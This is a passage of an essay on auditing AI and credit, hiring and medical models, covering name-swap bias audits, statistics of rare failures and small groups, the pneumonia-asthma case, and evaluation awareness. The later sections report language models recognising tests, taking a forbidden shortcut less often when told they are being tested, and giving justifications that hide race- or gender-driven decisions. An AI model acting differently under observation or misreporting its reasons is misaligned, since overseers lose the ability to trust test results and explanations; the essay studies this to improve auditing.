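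The average gap also hides many changed decisions. Llama-3.1-8B gave different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15% of the total, but most of these differences cancelled out in the average. Some of them may have nothing to do with race, since a model might react differently to any two names. Swapping one White name for another would show how often that happens.

Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, got a different result for gender by testing salary estimates instead. They made twelve versions of each of 2,484 anonymous résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. Five models estimated a salary for every version, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the male versions got higher average estimates, by between 0.98% and 2.82%. For GPT-4o-mini as an ordinary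 recruiter, the difference was $899.

Besides the different names, the résumés described male candidates with words like "decisive" and female candidates with words like "empathetic", so part of the gap was a response to the descriptions. When the researchers used the same descriptions in both versions of 300 résumés, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as the recruiter, but in only one of four acting as the senior expert. A test that changes several details at once is closer to a real application, but it doesn't show which change affected the result.

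Other audits add to the disagreement. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 study by An and colleagues in which a GPT model scored about 361,000 résumés, giving higher scores to women and lower ones to Black men. They also cite a 2025 study by Karvonen and Marks that found gaps of up to 12 points in favour of Black and female candidates once the prompts included realistic context. By contrast, *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a study by Vohra and Ravikiran that changed only names in hiring, lending and medical triage. None of its 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Asking the model to rank candidates instead of rating them made about as much difference as changing the names did.

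Correcting for multiple comparisons matters in any large audit. With 36 comparisons and the usual 5% threshold, a model with no bias would show about two statistically significant differences by chance, on average. In Gao's study, the small racial gaps for Gemini-2.5-flash and Grok-4.1-fast are no longer significant after correction.

An employer cannot safely assume that any of these results applies to its own system. It needs to test the model it uses, with its own prompt and the kind of output its recruiters rely on. Testing a language model this way takes little work, since a computer can generate thousands of pairs.

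### What New York's audit law has produced

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor check them for bias every year and to publish a summary. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and racial or ethnic group, which is the group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. If the toy loan model screened job applicants, the impact ratio for group B would be 0.5. The law sets no pass mark, so the employer would have to publish that figure but could keep using the tool unless another law forbade it.

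Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had student investigators check 391 employers and found that only 18 had posted an audit. The other 373 did not necessarily break the law, because employers have wide discretion to decide whether it covers their tools. A company that uses software to rank candidates can conclude that it needs no audit because people still make the decisions.

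Almost all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. Most hiring tools may select groups at similar rates, but the published figures probably make the tools look fairer than they are, because an employer whose audit turned out badly would have an incentive to decide that the law did not apply to it.

Lawsuits may produce more evidence. Many of the largest US companies use Workday's software to screen job applicants. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday must face class-action claims that it discriminated against Black, female and older applicants. Lawyers in such a case can demand records that outside researchers rarely see, including who applied and whom the software rejected.

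## Where behavioural testing falls short

A credit model or hiring tool can pass every test an auditor runs and still treat people badly in use. This can happen because the auditor ran too few tests or measured the wrong thing. Language models are also harder to test because they can often distinguish a test from real use.

### Rare faults

Suppose a model fails in a share *p* of its uses. If the tests are independent and resemble real use, the chance that *n* of them all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean result, an auditor can set that chance to 5%:

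(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a system passes n tests without a failure, the rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on its failure rate at about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who read reports of operations with no complications. After 3,000 tests without a failure, an auditor can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 0.1%, or 1,000 failures in a million uses. The true rate may be zero, but the tests cannot establish that. Lowering the limit to one failure per million uses would take three million tests without a failure.

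A perfect score on a behavioural test is weaker evidence of safety when the failure is already rare. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares two models on a benchmark of 520 harmful requests, where one model fails half as often as the other. If their failure rates are 1% and 0.5%, the safer model is about 14 times as likely to get a perfect score. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, it is only 1.3 times as likely, so a perfect score barely helps the tester tell which model they have.

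Deliberately looking for failures can be far more efficient than sampling requests. In one of Kaur's hypothetical examples, a skilled tester breaks an unsafe model 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time, so a failed attempt is nine times as likely with the safe model. But a tester who breaks both 90% of the time learns nothing from a failed attempt, so a high success rate does not by itself make a good test.

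*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) offers another partial answer. It measures risk on a continuous scale, rather than recording only passes and failures, and extrapolates from a small test to the number of queries expected in use. This needs far fewer queries, but the forecast's accuracy depends on how closely real queries resemble the test queries.

### Small groups

A sample that is large enough for the whole population can be far too small for the groups within it. Suppose an auditor divides a sample of 3,000 applicants by sex, six racial groups, five age bands and whether they have a disability. That makes 120 combinations, with an average of 25 people in each. If the model makes no mistakes about the 25 people in one combination, its error rate for such people could still be as high as 11%. A combination that makes up 0.1% of all applicants has a 5% chance of not appearing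 in the sample.

Comparing groups takes even more data. Detecting a two-point gap requires roughly 8,200 people per group, so 120 groups would require nearly a million applicants. Collecting more people from the large groups doesn't help much. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (2023) therefore treats unequal group sizes as a separate problem. With 100 people from a small group, the standard error of the gap cannot fall below 4.6 points, however many people the auditor adds from the other group.

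An auditor can avoid this by checking one trait at a time, but may then miss differences between combinations of traits. A bank could approve 60% of men in group A and 60% of women in group B, but only 40% of women in group A and 40% of men in group B. If the four combinations are equally common among applicants, the bank approves half of each sex and half of each group.

A finding of "no significant difference" may mean only that the sample was small. *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, a 2025 paper on models used in education, notes that studies reporting fair models have typically not considered whether they had enough data to detect unfairness.

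### Changed conditions and missing labels

Test results can also go out of date even if the model doesn't change. The toy loan model approves 20% of group B. If rising rents forced many of them to move and the share with a long residence fell from 40% to 20%, the model would approve only 10%. Last year's audit would still show 20%. Updating that figure would require repeating the test, unless the auditor knew the model's rule and could calculate the new figure from the new share of long-term residents.

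To repeat the test, the auditor needs to know each person's group. US lenders generally may not ask about race on an application for a credit card or a car loan, so auditors often have to guess race from other information. Errors in these guesses can distort the result in either direction.

Suppose a bank approves 40% of applicants in group A and 20% in group B. An auditor guesses each applicant's group from their name and is right 70% of the time, regardless of whether the bank approved them. The people labelled A are then 70% A and 30% B, and those labelled B are the reverse. The auditor measures approval rates of 34% and 26%, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to eight. An auditor who knows how often the guesses are wrong can correct for this.

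Guessing group membership from length of residence would also be right 70% of the time, but the model uses residence in its decisions. It approves half of the people with a long residence and none of the others, so the measured gap would be 50 points. Two equally accurate ways of guessing would therefore give gaps of eight and 50 points. A matched-pair test avoids the guessing because the auditor assigns the trait, but the loan model has no field for group membership that the auditor could change.

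### Asthma and pneumonia

Even with complete records, tests compare a model's outputs with a standard that somebody chose. Cost was a poor standard for the health-care algorithm, but a model that predicts an outcome as clearly important as death can also be dangerous to use.

In the mid-1990s, a US research project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset they ranked patients by risk with an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

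Another team on the project was training a less accurate model made of readable rules. One of its rules was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls asking the project's doctors about it. They thought the pattern was probably real. Asthmatics notice breathing trouble early and get to hospital sooner, and hospitals often sent those with pneumonia straight to intensive care. The care was so effective that these patients died less often than others.

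The prediction was accurate for patients who got that care. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home would have withheld the care that made it accurate. The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern about asthma. They could have corrected the networks for asthma, but they didn't know what else the networks had learned, so they chose logistic regression. That model had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could see its weight for asthma and change it.

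In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues trained a GAM with ten pairwise terms on 9,847 patients from one of the project's datasets and tested it on another 4,352. Its AUC was 0.858, slightly better than the 0.846 of a random forest and the 0.849 of boosted trees. The GAM predicted lower risk for asthmatics. It also predicted lower risk for people with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, two patterns the original project had missed. The researchers suspected that these two groups, like the asthmatics, had received faster or more aggressive care, but they had not confirmed it.

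Testing on held-out patients would have rewarded the error, because those patients had received the same care as the ones in the training data. Suppose 5% of asthmatics die when they get intensive care and 30% would die at home. One model predicts a 5% risk for them and another predicts 30%. Among 100 held-out asthmatics, all treated intensively, about five die. The first model's average squared error is 0.0475 and the second's is 0.11, so the model that would send asthmatics home scores better. Caruana said in a 2022 talk that the real model also gets higher test accuracy by learning these patterns. Testing on more patients from the same hospitals would only have made the wrong answer look more certain.

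A trial that followed the model's advice would have exposed the fault, but patients might have died. A directional check would have been safer. The researchers could have changed "asthma" from no to yes in a neural network's input and seen whether the predicted risk fell. With only 46 features, they could have checked every one this way, so the case does not prove that only an interpretable model can reveal such a fault.

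The GAM's advantage was that it showed patterns nobody had thought to test for. The odd shape of its heart-rate curve led the researchers to discover that the data contained no heart rates between 40 and 120, apparently because someone had recorded every normal value as zero. People still have to notice such patterns, and most of the data scientists who examined a GAM with planted faults missed several of the faults.

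Whether the asthma pattern is a fault depends on what the model is used for. Caruana points out that an insurer forecasting its costs would want the model to include it, since asthmatics will keep receiving intensive care. If the model is used to decide whom to admit, the researchers could delete the asthma term or change it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. They would need medical judgement to decide by how much, because the data contain too little about asthmatics whom hospitals sent home.

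### Models that recognise tests

A credit-scoring model gives the same score whether the applicant is real or invented by an auditor, but a language model may respond differently if something in the prompt suggests a test. Researchers call a model's ability to distinguish tests from real use "evaluation awareness".

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models 746 transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The models' AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is chance. Within each company's family, the newest model did best. Some of these results may reflect the style of the transcripts, since the ratings of real conversations depended partly on which model had taken part. The models were also asked directly, so the experiment measured whether they can recognise a test, not how they act when they do.

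Other evidence suggests that models distinguish tests from real use even when they aren't directly asked to. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found an internal difference between test prompts and real ones in all six models it examined. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no test recognition to nearly the American level within months.

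AI companies now acknowledge the problem in their system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models. Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model had often stated that it was being tested (quoted in Willison, 2025). The tests were many variants of three extreme scenarios, so even thousands of runs would have amounted to far fewer independent tests. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 also recognised tests at a significant rate and did not always say so.

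OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. According to the news site Transformer, the outside evaluator Apollo Research concluded that the model recognised tests so often that its low rate of misbehaviour in them was not substantial evidence about alignment either way.

It is less clear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* reports a quick experiment from November 2026 in which peralice gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that it could complete by taking a forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when told in the prompt that the task was part of a test of behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the figures were 57% and 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers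 a single task, but the drop for Fable 5.2 is too large to ignore.

Anthropic's figures do not establish how much test recognition changes a model's behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company found signs that recognising a test had influenced a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. The system card gives little indication whether those choices were better or worse than the ones the model would otherwise have made.

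More reassuringly, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they had written that they were being tested. A model that recognises a test can also behave worse in it than in real use, if it treats the situation as a simulation in which nobody can get hurt. But it could also behave badly in real use if it mistakes a real situation for a simulation.

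If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, running more tests does not show how it will behave in real use. If it recognises all 3,000 of its tests and behaves well in each, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.1% for its failure rate in tests, but no limit for its failure rate in real use.

### What more access would add

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need two kinds of access beyond a model's inputs and outputs. White-box access lets them examine the model's internal workings and train it further. "Outside-the-box" access gives them information about how the developer built the model and how people will use it, including training data, documentation and the results of internal tests.

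One argument against relying on testing alone is that there are far too many possible inputs to try them all. Testers have to choose, and their choices determine what they find. A developer who knows the tests can also correct the model's outputs on those cases without fixing the underlying fault. An auditor who sees only a chatbot's final output cannot tell whether the model itself is safe or a separate filter is blocking its harmful answers.

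The argument for outside information is the most convincing part. Looking inside a model would not have revealed the label behind the health-care algorithm's racial gap or the hospital care behind the asthma pattern. Further training is also useful because it can reveal harmful abilities that a developer has suppressed but not removed, and that ordinary questions may miss.

The case for reading a model's internals is weaker. Casper and colleagues say that thoroughly understanding a model's computation could provide evidence that a failure will not occur, which a finite number of tests cannot guarantee. This is true in principle, but they acknowledge that nobody knows how to do such an analysis for large models. They give the example of an auditor checking whether a chatbot panders to users' politics. A chatbot that did not represent a user's politics internally could hardly adapt to them.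 But a capable model will almost certainly represent something so relevant to a conversation, and finding that representation would not show that the model panders.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends input-output access as the minimum that every audit needs. Such access works on any kind of model and provides concrete evidence about the system people will use. The two papers are compatible, since input-output access can be necessary without being sufficient. But *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* also says that the results of such audits are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. That claim is too strong, because a model that can recognise an audit may behave differently during one.

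Developers object that wider access could leak their models or trade secrets. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors could run their analyses remotely without being able to copy the model, or work at the developer's offices under confidentiality agreements. Nuclear inspectors and financial auditors already work under comparable rules. Casper and colleagues do not report an experiment in which auditors with different levels of access examine the same model, so they cannot say how many more faults the extra access would find.

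### A hiring test that missed the bias

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, provide evidence on both approaches from one experiment. They gave language models real résumés from information technology workers and asked whether to interview each candidate. They varied the names and pronouns on each résumé to suggest that the candidate was Black or White and a man or a woman. They also told the models not to discriminate, using four wordings of the instruction.

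This seemed to work in a simple version of the test, where the four open models had racial gaps of less than about two percentage points. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the job's location, the company's name and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. The instructions against bias stayed the same, but Mistral Small's gap rose from 2 points to 11. Across all the models and settings, gaps in interview rates reached 12 points and consistently favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men.

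Small changes to the prompt had effects that were hard to predict. With Meta's company description, three commercial models had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. The gaps disappeared when the models wrote out their reasoning first, then returned when the prompt said only the top 10% of candidates should get an interview. Removing the passages about diversity from Meta's description made little difference. Taking names off the résumés would not have been enough either, because the models also favoured candidates whose résumés mentioned a historically Black college.

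Keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o found no mention of race or gender in the models' written justifications. The researchers then looked at 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet had changed its decision when the candidate's apparent race or gender changed, and found that its reasoning never acknowledged either one. In one pair with the same military and government career, the model accepted the Black woman, describing her skills as transferable, but rejected the White man, citing the same background as a reason against him.

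Some of the 63 decisions may have changed for reasons unrelated to race or gender, and in those cases the reasoning was complete. But a gap of 10 to 11 points in one direction cannot be mostly accidental, and someone reading only the justifications would have had no reason to suspect it.

Karvonen and Marks then tried to remove the bias from inside the open models. They compared a model's average internal activity on prompts about Black and White people, and treated the difference as its representation of race. While the model processed a résumé, they shifted its activity along that direction to the midpoint between the two averages. They did the same for gender. The gaps fell below 2.5 points in all cases and below one point in most, including when the only clue to race was the applicant's college. They derived the representations from a separate set of invented scenarios, so the method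 was not simply fitted to these résumés.

The correction had side effects that varied widely between models. MMLU is a general-knowledge exam for language models.

| Model | MMLU score before and after | Share of candidates accepted before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.8% after, from 79.9% | 32.9% after, from 39.7% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.2% after, from 75.7% | 79.3% after, from 79.6% |
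| Gemma-3 27B | 76.2% after, from 77.3% | 86.7% after, from 83.1% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 69.5% after, from 73.2% | 67.0% after, from 53.5% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute these changes in acceptance rates, measured on the realistic prompts, mainly to the removal of bias, but that cannot be the whole explanation for Gemma-3 12B. Closing a 12-point gap by moving both groups to a rate between the original two would change the average by at most six points. The average rose by 13.5 points, so the edit also made the model more likely to accept candidates in general. An employer would want to know whether the additional candidates were qualified, but the experiment did not measure this.

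Also, only someone who can alter the model's internals can use the method, and an employer using a commercial chatbot usually can't. The study covered two racial groups and two genders, and most of its prompts had no detailed job description. Adding one might change the results again.

### Using inspection to choose the tests

In the hiring study, output tests found the bias, inspection showed where to intervene, and output tests then confirmed that the edit had reduced the bias. In the pneumonia case, inspection came first and suggested which patients to worry about. Neither curves nor internal representations show how much harm a fault does in practice, so someone still has to measure it.

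Inspecting a model helps a tester mainly by shortening the search for faults. Suppose a credit model wrongly rejects 30% of a rare kind of applicant, who makes up one in 3,000. The fault then affects one application in 10,000, and a tester who draws applicants at random needs about 30,000 of them for a 95% chance of seeing it once. If a curve in the model leads the tester to suspect this kind of applicant, nine tests on such people give about the same chance. About 320 would measure the failure rate to within five percentage points. Multiplying that rate by the share of applicants who are of this kind gives about 100 wrong rejections per million applications.

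Inspection can also raise false alarms, because a model may represent a candidate's race internally without race affecting its decisions. Karvonen and Marks looked for internal signs during the simple test that a model would become biased in the realistic one. They found a suggestive correlation, but they had few models, and attempts to predict which instructions would fail gave inconsistent results.

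Testers may most need to inspect a model's internals when it can recognise a test, because its outputs may not show how it behaves with real users. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes work by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They then intervened on its internals and got it to behave during a test as it did with real users. They could confirm this because they had trained the difference into the model themselves, but a tester who tries the same thing on an ordinary model has no known answer to check the result against.
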